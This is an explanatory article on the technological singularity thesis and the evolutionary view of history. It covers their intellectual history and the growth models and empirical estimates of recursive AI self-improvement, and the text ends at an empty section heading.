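# The technological singularity and the view that human history is part of a larger evolution of life and technology

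## What the singularity thesis and the evolutionary view claim

The technological singularity is a hypothesised period in which technological progress becomes so fast that human life changes radically and past experience is no longer a guide. Most writers who expect one tie it to artificial intelligence. They argue that once machines can design other machines, the speed of human thought will no longer limit progress. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it in a 2005 book, but parts of it are much older.

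The singularity thesis is often paired with a broader claim, the evolutionary-process view. It holds that human history is one stage in a continuous evolution of matter, life and technology that began long before people existed and may continue after them. On this view, humans are neither the centre nor the purpose of the process. Astronomers call the long version of this history cosmic evolution. Steven J. Dick, a historian of astronomy, describes it as the idea that the galaxy, the solar system, the Earth and humankind all belong to one evolving story, and says it took hold gradually during the twentieth century.

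A reader can accept either the singularity thesis or the evolutionary view without the other. Kurzweil presents them as a single theory, in which the singularity is the next stage of a development that started with the big bang.

### Holding one claim without the other

The usual argument for a runaway rise in machine intelligence comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The premises concern machine design and do not depend on the age of the universe, the origin of life or any law of rising complexity, so a young-earth creationist could accept them.

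In a passage of the same paper that appears on organism.earth's *Irving John Good*, Good suggested that "metaphysically" one might regard the attainment of understanding as the function of evolution. The remark is an aside, with an exclamation mark, in a discussion of how brains store meaning economically, and he doesn't use it in his argument for an intelligence explosion. He also described his machine in terms of what it would mean for people, calling it the last invention that they need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

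In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) accepts cosmic evolution in full, from the first particles to jet aircraft, and accepts that a technological singularity is near. But he uses "singularity" to mean any major evolutionary milestone, such as the formation of stars and galaxies, the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms or the birth of language. People have a particular reason to care about the next one, since it may threaten them, but Chaisson sees no reason to rank it above the others. He thinks his data are too weak to settle whether people will merge with machines, lose out to them or live alongside them.

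The computer scientist Amnon Eden, who co-edited the volume in which Chaisson's chapter appeared, holds in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful account of a singularity combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level). According to Eden, Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. Chaisson clearly rejects discontinuity, but it is less clear that he accepts superintelligence, because he measures complexity and warns that a high complexity score does not make a computer more intelligent than a person.

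Someone could go further than Chaisson and accept the whole cosmic story while expecting no singularity, since nothing in the history of stars and cells rules out a future without one. Vinge (1993) described what that future might look like in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Hardware would stop improving on trend because nobody could automate the design work needed to sustain the trend, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would enjoy a golden age that was also an end of progress.

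### Three meanings of "singularity"

People who expect a singularity mean different things by the word. In his short essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these meanings into three groups and gave each a modest "core" claim and a "strong" one. He called the limit to foresight the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim |
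|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect as much change as they have already lived through will expect too little | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and forecasters can therefore date new technologies with fair precision |
| Intelligence explosion | Technology that improves on human intelligence closes a loop, because smarter minds can make further improvements | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots up until it meets physical limits |
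| Limit to foresight | Minds beyond the human level will make a future that differs from the past in kind | Predicting what such a mind will do takes a mind at least as intelligent, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable |

The core claims support one another. If change feeds on itself, it may well produce machines that improve machines, and a world shaped by such machines would be strange to people living now. The strong claims, however, tend to contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict something about 2099. The forecast contradicts absolute unpredictability because it is a guess about what minds greater than the forecaster's will build. It also contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion, because human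 engineers thinking at human speed produced the trend so far, and designers that think at the speed of transistors would have no reason to keep to it.

Yudkowsky gives no example of a conflict between the explosion and the limit to foresight, but the claim that intelligence will climb rapidly until it reaches physical limits provides one. It predicts a good deal about the world after superhuman minds appear, so it contradicts the view that nothing about that world is predictable. The core claims do not conflict with one another, which is one reason to ask how strong a version a speaker intends in any statement about "the singularity".

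Other uses of the word are looser. Yudkowsky mentions an old definition from the Extropians, a futurist movement, who placed the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. He objects that this is only a definition, with no premises or conclusions. The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini mention a count of nine overlapping accounts in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), their study of how people argue about the future of AI. Eden draws a distinction that applies across all these accounts, between writers who expect artificial minds to overtake people and writers who expect people to become superintelligent themselves by merging with their technology. He thinks much of the public quarrel comes from confusing the two.

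These differences affect what current announcements mean. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, but he described it as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. That description fits accelerating change rather than a sudden explosion or a future that cannot be forecast.

### The ideas in order

*Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis* (Prasad, 2019) traces the idea to the French mathematician and revolutionary Nicolas de Condorcet (1743–1794). Condorcet proved that if many people judge a yes-or-no question independently, each with a better than even chance of being right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as their number grows. Prasad connects this theorem to a feedback loop in Condorcet's thought, in which sounder collective judgement improves schooling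 and medicine, people become better informed and more numerous, and their collective judgement improves again. The title "first intelligence explosion hypothesis" is somewhat generous, because the theorem only describes a probability approaching its maximum of one. The acceleration comes from the historical sketch that Condorcet wrote in hiding during the Terror.

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, extended the idea of evolution to machines four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, he treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the earliest types of "mechanical life". It is uncertain how seriously he meant this. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he explained that he had meant the chapter on machines in his novel *Erewhon* only to show how one can defend an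 absurd proposition with a little ingenuity.

In essays of 1904 and 1909, the American historian Henry Adams generalized the growth of coal production into a law of acceleration. Fisher and Severini recount that he expected progress to look like a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Between the world wars, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky and the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin applied the evolutionary view to the whole planet. Both used the word "noosphere" for a sphere of human thought that transforms the Earth as life had before it. Teilhard expected the noosphere to converge on a final unity, which he called the Omega Point.

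The word "singularity" entered this discussion through Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The words are Ulam's, written from memory, and he did not say which of the two men chose the phrase, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own. The passage does not mention intelligent machines. It follows a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose its present curiosity about science, in a paragraph on the value that civilisation puts on abstract work. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a point near which a mathematical function comes arbitrarily close to every value, but it is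 unclear whether either man intended that sense.

Good's 1965 paper contributed the idea of intelligent machines but did not rely on a general acceleration of technology. Vinge combined the two ideas. The earliest citation for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is his January 1983 article in the magazine *Omni*. There he compared the creation of intelligences greater than the human to the centre of a black hole, and complained that it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible to write. A decade later, in a paper given at a NASA symposium, he said he would be surprised if such intelligences were created before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who he thought was still considering normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be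 a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbs.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that robots would exceed people in reasoning and behaviour within about fifty years. The title presents the machines as humanity's offspring. Kurzweil, in books from 1990 onwards, extended the trend of improving computer chips back to the first chemical structures and forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s. He predicted that intelligence would then spread from Earth and fill the universe. Kurzweil combined the singularity thesis and the evolutionary view into one doctrine, and many later readers have met them only in that form.

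### What a human-centred cosmology is

A human-centred cosmology is any picture of the universe that makes human beings its centre, purpose or final product. The Christian picture familiar to educated Europeans in the Middle Ages was one example. In it, the Earth stood in the middle of the heavens, and God, the highest being, made humans in his own image and gave them dominion over the other creatures. History ran from the creation, through the redemption of humankind, to a last judgement, and it centred on human souls.

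A cosmology can be human-centred without being religious. Condorcet's history of progress gives humankind the place that salvation had in the older story. In *Progress of the Human Mind*, he set out to show that nature "has set no term to the perfection of human faculties", and that progress may vary in speed but will not reverse as long as the Earth keeps its place and escapes a general catastrophe. In the closing chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he asked why, if past experience allows us to forecast natural events, the history of mankind should not allow us to forecast its destiny. In this account, the planet is only the setting, and the human species alone acts, improving its knowledge, its morals and eventually its body. Many secular people still hold some version of this view, in which history is the record of human progress and technology is one of humanity's achievements.

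A person can believe in accelerating progress and still place humankind at the centre, as Condorcet did. Technological evolution would displace this human-centred picture only if technology belonged to a process that began before human beings and does not have them as its goal. Tools and machines would then be more than human achievements, because the same process that produced humans would have gone on to produce them, and they might continue to develop in forms that depend less and less on humans.

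Writers who accept that humankind is not the goal of cosmic history disagree about whether anything else is. Chaisson draws cosmic history as an arrow of time, but insists that the arrow points only to the future in general, not to humankind or anything else in particular. Kurzweil gives intelligence the central role. In his account, the meaning and purpose of the universe is the growth of order, and human beings matter because intelligence passes through them as it spreads outwards. This displaces humankind less than it first appears to, because the process still has a purpose, the decisive event still takes place on Earth, and the beings who inherit the cosmos are partly human. A critic could fairly say that Kurzweil keeps the older picture and changes only the final product.

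In every version, the displacement of human beings concerns their place in an explanation of the universe. A diagram of cosmic history does not show whether their interests count for less as a result, which is a moral question.

### Four strengths of claim

Much of the disagreement over both views arises because people shift between claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or the energy that flows through each gram of a system, has risen over some period. People can settle this with data once they agree on what to measure.

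A process has a direction, and not just a trend, if something in it makes further change of the same kind more likely than change of another kind. A coin can land heads ten times in a row, which is a trend, without being biased towards heads. Anyone who infers a direction from a trend must therefore explain what mechanism produces the trend and why that mechanism should continue to work.

A process can have a direction without having a goal. Explanation by a goal, or teleology, accounts for a process by the end state it is said to tend towards. A river flows downhill and usually ends in the sea, but gravity and the shape of the land, rather than the sea, explain its course. Similarly, evidence that evolution tends towards greater complexity would leave open whether complexity is its goal.

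Inevitabilism, the claim that an outcome will happen whatever people decide, does not follow from a goal either. The end of an acorn is, in a loose sense, an oak, but most acorns rot or feed animals. Inevitabilism also does not need a goal. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", and he based this on competition between countries. Every advance in automation, he argued, brings such economic and military advantages that a country which forbids it merely lets another get there first. This argument involves no cosmic purpose, so the label "teleological", which Fisher and Severini attach to Vinge's position, fits Kurzweil much better. Kurzweil calls the singularity humanity's destiny and holds all four claims.

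Fisher and Severini usefully distinguish writers who think a radical transformation is certain from those who think it is likely. They place the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the second group because he made the outcome depend on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence proving feasible, and allowed that either condition might fail. Unlike inevitabilism, a forecast of this kind is compatible with people changing course.

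Chaisson is a careful writer, but he skips a step in his argument about machines. He documents a trend and finds no purpose, design or progress towards a goal in it, though he concedes that he cannot prove their absence. He describes the path of evolution as unpredictable and says that he cannot determine from his data what will become of humankind. Yet when he asks whether people should halt the growth of machines, he replies that they "should not and could not", citing the natural rise of the curves on his graphs. A record of past growth cannot show that people are unable to change its course. Vinge at least names a mechanism, and even he leaves people some influence. He compares the singularity to an avalanche, which small things set off, and thinks that those who start it are free to choose its initial conditions.

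## How self-improving machines could cause runaway growth

Most forecasts of a singularity rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to making better AI systems, which then contribute more. The 1965 argument by Good that this would lead to an explosion has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including machine design, so it can design better machines than they can.
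2. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on for many generations.
3. Machine intelligence will therefore explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left the second step unstated, and it does not follow from the first. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, being a better designer than people, can build one better than itself. Nothing guarantees that its successor can do the same, or that the improvements stay large. Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on. The improvements never stop, but no machine is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original makers.

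### The premise that does the work

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that its assumptions are easier to see. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His version runs:

1. People will build AI before long.
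2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers qualifies every line of his argument with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban or a lack of desire. He thinks a lack of motivation or active prevention is the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen. His conclusion is therefore compatible with people deciding against an explosion. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two.

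He supports the step from AI to AI+ by arguing that most methods of making AI can be extended. Programmers can usually improve a program or learning algorithm that already works, although a better simulation of a human brain might not be more intelligent. He argues for the step from AI+ to AI++ by induction. If each system can build a successor that exceeds its intelligence by the same ratio, the series eventually passes any given level of intelligence.

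The induction assumes that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% is his example of how the thesis could fail. The thesis does not have to hold forever or for every kind of machine. A hundred or so steps within one family of designs would be enough, if they add up to superintelligence.

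In its favour, Chalmers argues that modest differences in ability between people seem to produce very large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, which an average person would not have done. The example is weak evidence, because nobody knows how large Turing's advantage was, and he also had the training and colleagues that the work required. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a sceptical case drawn from computer science, an "intelligence fizzle" in which performance rises only with the logarithm of effort. A machine that put 1,000 units of work into improving itself would then gain about 6.908 units, and reinvesting those would raise the return to only about 6.915.

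Even if the proportionality thesis is true, the speed of growth depends on how long each generation of machines takes. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, machines need 49 generations to become 100 times as intelligent as they were at the start. That is about half a century if a generation takes a year, and less than a year if it takes a week.

Chalmers and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), both distinguish an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. In a speed explosion, AI designers run on the chips they design, so they get faster without necessarily becoming more intelligent. Suppose each doubling of chip speed takes them two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the designers now run twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the total never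 exceeds four years.

### The growth equation

To study how fast such a process runs, economists and computer scientists often represent capability by a number, A, and relate its growth to its present size:

dA/dt = k·A^r

The left-hand side is the rate at which A increases, k sets the general pace, and r is the return to capability. Each time A doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^r. The table shows three cases in which A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year.

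| Year | r = 0.5, so A = (1 + t/4)^2 | r = 1, so A = e^(t/2) | r = 1.5, so A = (1 − t/4)^−2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, in this case 1.66 years and then 2.34. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes 1.39 years. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. With r = 1.5 they take 1.17 years, 0.83, 0.59 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to four years. This is hyperbolic growth, and year four is its finite-time singularity. Some economists also find hyperbolic growth in the long history of world population. During the first year the three curves lie close together, so an observer with rough measurements could easily mistake one for another.

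Any value of r above 1 produces a singularity. With the same k and starting point, it occurs at year 20 if r = 1.1 and at year 200 if r = 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, also found that the singularity moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1 but never disappears.

If every generation takes equally long, Chalmers's proportionality thesis corresponds to r = 1, because A then grows by a constant percentage per generation. A singularity in this equation therefore also requires the percentage gains to grow or the generations to get shorter.

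### What a runaway requires of research

Whether r exceeds 1 depends on how research works. In August 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, took the exponent apart with a model that the economist Charles Jones had published in 1995 to explain the growth of technology in general:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers doing the same work or getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.68 times as fast. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so progress is slower than exponential if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones explained exponential progress by population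 growth, which supplies more and more researchers.

AI changes the model because software can increase the supply of researchers. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A now stand for their efficiency, meaning the amount of research work that each unit of computing power delivers. With a fixed amount of computing power, C, the research workforce is L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

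dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β, and r exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. When efficiency doubles, the workforce doubles too, which raises the percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^λ. Meanwhile, harder ideas lower it by a factor of 2^β. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.25, the growth rate rises by about 41% with each doubling and r is 1.5, as in the last column of the table. If β were larger than λ, the same feedback loop would exist but would gradually lose force. (Other writers, including Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use the letter r for the ratio λ/β. The threshold is 1 in both notations.)

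The derivation assumes that more AI researchers can make progress without more computing power for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as a separate condition. If research needs both labour and computing power, and neither can replace the other, the explosion stops no matter how much thinking the AI systems do.

Spending more money or hiring more people does not help meet the condition on λ and β. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and finds that extra resources speed up progress without changing which of the two is stronger. The growth equation has the same property, so rapid progress is poor evidence of a runaway. If k were ten times larger in the first column of the table, that curve would stay ahead of the r =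 1.5 curve for the first 3.6 years, until both reached 100.

### Earlier equations and the border of a singularity

Decades earlier, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had modelled a similar feedback loop, in which a research community buys AI systems to enlarge itself. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) assumes that the community's growth depends on its spending and on how much computing a dollar buys, and that the price of computing falls faster when the community is larger. Under these assumptions, the community grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, so its size reaches infinity at a fixed date.

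In Solomonoff's model, the time needed to reach infinite capacity rises much more slowly than spending falls. A community that spends enough to match its own human capacity within a year, at the starting price of computing, gets there in four to five years. One that spends a hundredth as much takes a little over 21 years.

Moravec (1999) first supposed, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, that each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Under this assumption, progress is exponential if people add knowledge at a steady rate, but it leads to a singularity if computers do the research themselves. He soon decided that the assumption was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. When he weakened the assumption step by step, the singularity remained if computing power was proportional to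 the square of knowledge, but disappeared if computing power was proportional to knowledge itself.

Ord uses a general test to find the border. Let dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays positive. At a given level of A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

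If the integral is finite, its value is the time at which A reaches infinity. For the r = 1.5 case in the table, this is exactly four years. For exponential growth the integral is infinite, so A keeps rising but never reaches a singularity.

Some functions lie between these cases. If dA/dt = A log A, A grows faster than any exponential, but the integral is still infinite, so A is finite on every date. Starting from 2, with time in years and natural logarithms, A reaches about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four. Growth might take this form if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed slightly more as their number grew, for instance by learning from the others' results. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this equation to the ones with a singularity because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

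Equations of this kind have only a narrow region between exponential growth and a singularity. Squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back. Ord admits that this would be little more than a curiosity if progress were continuous.

### Generation time

AI systems improve in steps, however. Somebody has to design, train, test and deploy a new model before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and it matters more than the size of each improvement.

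Suppose a system starts at level 1 and gains only 1 level with each generation. The first generation takes one year, the next half a year, the next a quarter, and so on. Infinitely many generations fit into two years, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so the system passes every finite level before the end of the second year.

If each generation always takes one year and adds the square of the current level, A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in the fifth year. A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. If A instead grew continuously at a rate equal to its square, it would reach infinity after one year.

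Ord proves that a singularity in such a step-by-step process requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that A rises without limit over the generations. For example, generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so they rule out a singularity no matter what each generation achieves.

The example with shrinking generations also shows that a singularity may involve little growth in practice. One second before the end of the second year, the system has completed 25 generations and stands at only 26. Its next generation would have to design, build and deploy a successor in less than a second.

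It is hard to see how real research could do this. The loops that Ord lists take from decades (a new technology for making chips) to months (a better way of training a model) to seconds (changes to the software in which a model runs). The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system better at research, and they would probably run out of improvements if nothing else changed. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, a system that improves by a constant percentage per generation grows exponentially.

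Delays also limit growth in other models. Li and colleagues find that a fixed delay of any length prevents a singularity in their equations, although growth can still be doubly exponential, as it is with A log A. In Burtsev's model, the delay limits how quickly a small gain can grow in a self-amplifying system. If every gain in capability leads to a gain 1.5 times as large a year later, its effect cannot double in less than about 1.7 years, however many resources the developers add.

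Delays can greatly slow a chain reaction. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Yudkowsky explains that the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction of these neutrons arrived late. If none had been late, the same multiplication would have doubled it every tenth of a second. He gives the example as an illustration and warns against treating it as an argument about AI.

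Ord's result removes the prediction of infinite growth, but most of the danger could remain. He expects that in a plausible explosion, growth would speed up while machines take over work that people now do at human pace, then continue exponentially at a much higher rate, and finally level off. If AI made research just ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

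### What the infinity means

An equation that puts a singularity in year four will presumably stop being accurate before then. Solomonoff wrote in 1985 that infinities in science usually show the equations are breaking down, and Ord doubts anybody in the field expects a real infinity. Capability might reach a limit, or generations might become as short as they can be. The hyperbola could still describe much of the process well, just as an exponential describes the early growth of a bacterial colony that will later run out of food.

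Knowing the date helps very little in predicting how far the process will go. In the r = 1.5 example, growth stops after 3.6 years if the ceiling is 100 times the starting level, and after 3.996 years if it is a million times the starting level. The second ceiling is ten thousand times higher, but growth reaches it less than five months later. Chalmers thought that machines might approach the physical limits of speed and intelligence. Ord lists several reasons they could stall well below those limits, including the limits of a particular chip technology, of neural networks as a design, and of the available training data.

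An infinity can also be an artefact of the measure. Suppose a system fails at 10% of its tasks and its failure rate falls linearly to zero over ten years. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10 and reaches 20 after five years, 100 after nine, and infinity after ten. These figures fit the growth equation exactly, with r = 2, but the system has only become reliable at one set of tasks, and may not have improved itself. Ord makes the same point about the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at tasks like those in the test, but might still lack abilities that the test leaves out.

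### Why an efficiency explosion is not yet an intelligence explosion

In the version of Jones's model that applies to AI, A measures efficiency. If A undergoes runaway growth, the same computers can run more and more copies of an AI researcher, or run each copy faster, but in the model the researchers do not become more intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and considers it a lower bound on what might happen, since the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. He adds that there is still no model of an actual intelligence explosion.

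Adding more researchers may not make up for lower ability. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and replaces the equation's single workforce with a long list of research tasks, a share of which AI can do. The tasks depend on one another, so the ones that only people can do hold back the rest.

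If research tasks depend on one another as much as Tadepalli assumes, AI that can do half of them could raise research output to at most about six times what people achieve alone, no matter how efficient it became. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times. Widening the range of tasks AI can do is also not enough by itself, because a fixed amount of computing power would then be spread over more tasks.

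A runaway in this model needs two conditions. Suppose that a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. Then both of these must hold:

- λη > β
- λμ > (1 − σ)β

The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If η is 1, the condition on efficiency is λ > β, as in Jones's model, and the condition on capability is an additional requirement. Tadepalli's model has no generation time, so Ord's objection to a literal singularity also applies to it. The model measures capability by the share of existing research tasks that AI can do, which leaves out any research that people cannot do.

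A model of an intelligence explosion needs a measure of intelligence, but there is no agreed measure. *Against the singularity hypothesis* treats choosing one as the first thing any such hypothesis must do. The choice can affect whether growth looks steady or exponential. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which is used to rank players, but the scale is logarithmic, so the odds of a program beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Chalmers concedes that his argument will fail on some logarithmic scale even if it succeeds on an ordinary one. A singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

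Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. It applies to any ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and programming is a likely example. Other abilities would then grow explosively only to the extent that they improve along with that ability. Ord gives a reason to doubt that all of them would. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and unlimited computing power might not produce the same progress on other problems.

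## How strong the self-improvement loop is in practice

The growth models show what a runaway would require. Whether AI research meets that requirement depends on how much each gain in AI capability contributes to the next one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) roughly estimates this contribution. Its estimate concerns self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute (the computing power that developers use to create a model). AI companies have been adding staff and chips, so progress could speed up for years without meeting this definition.

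### Multiplying around the loop

The loop has three links. Research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in its output caused by a 1% change in its input, and multiply the three. If the product is above 1, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, so the acceleration sustains itself. If it is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last.

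For the first link, they compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that training a model to a given level takes about a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so 1% more effort has come with about 1% more efficiency. This return of 1 corresponds to the ratio λ/β in Jones's model, so it already accounts for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find.

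For the second link, capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many standard tests into one score. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to this score.

There is almost no evidence on the third link. To meet the condition, a gain of 0.065 points would have to raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic, which develops both models, would have met the condition if switching to the newer one had made its research 15% more productive.

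Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers any faster. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude, and a 9% increase for each of the 16 points compounds to roughly that much. At 9% per point, the product of the three links is a little under 0.6, so the loop fades out.

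Cunningham and colleagues think the third link is getting stronger. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can hide such a rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added a 19% gain, which is above the threshold. But they also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

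The threshold is just as uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. In the table, only the yearly gain in efficiency changes.

| Efficiency multiplies each year by | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 | 2.10 | 7% |

Researchers have published all four of these rates. The two lower ones cover only pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, while the two higher ones cover a model's entire development. If the highest is right, the loop may already sustain itself. But research effort may be growing faster than the threefold rate assumed in the calculation, which would make the return lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

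Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about a runaway, more than knowing everything else in the model would. Among the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, 85% produced a runaway, while none did among the slowest fifth.

The rate of algorithmic progress is hard to measure from outside the companies. Researchers usually calculate it as the growth in capability that computing power does not explain, and Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates of the computing power behind models since 2024 are uncertain. If researchers have overestimated the growth in computing power, they have underestimated algorithmic progress, and the true threshold is lower than 15%. If they have made the opposite error, the threshold is higher.

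### Why Naam finds a larger gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

Naam's chart of the loop uses their model, so the difference probably comes from the inputs. The 9% estimate assumes that the reported fourfold gain is accurate and applies to all of research. But the staff were describing their own work, and research also needs computing power. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If human work accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in that work makes each index point worth only about 3%, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger. If the real gain is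 only twofold, the highest figure in a 2026 METR survey of technical workers, the loop would have to be about eleven times stronger. Together, these two corrections reproduce Naam's range.

Naam's figure is therefore a plausible estimate of the average since early 2025. It is less useful as a forecast, because the third link should strengthen as AI takes over more of the research. Naam expects very rapid progress even without runaway self-improvement, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

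### What would change with full automation

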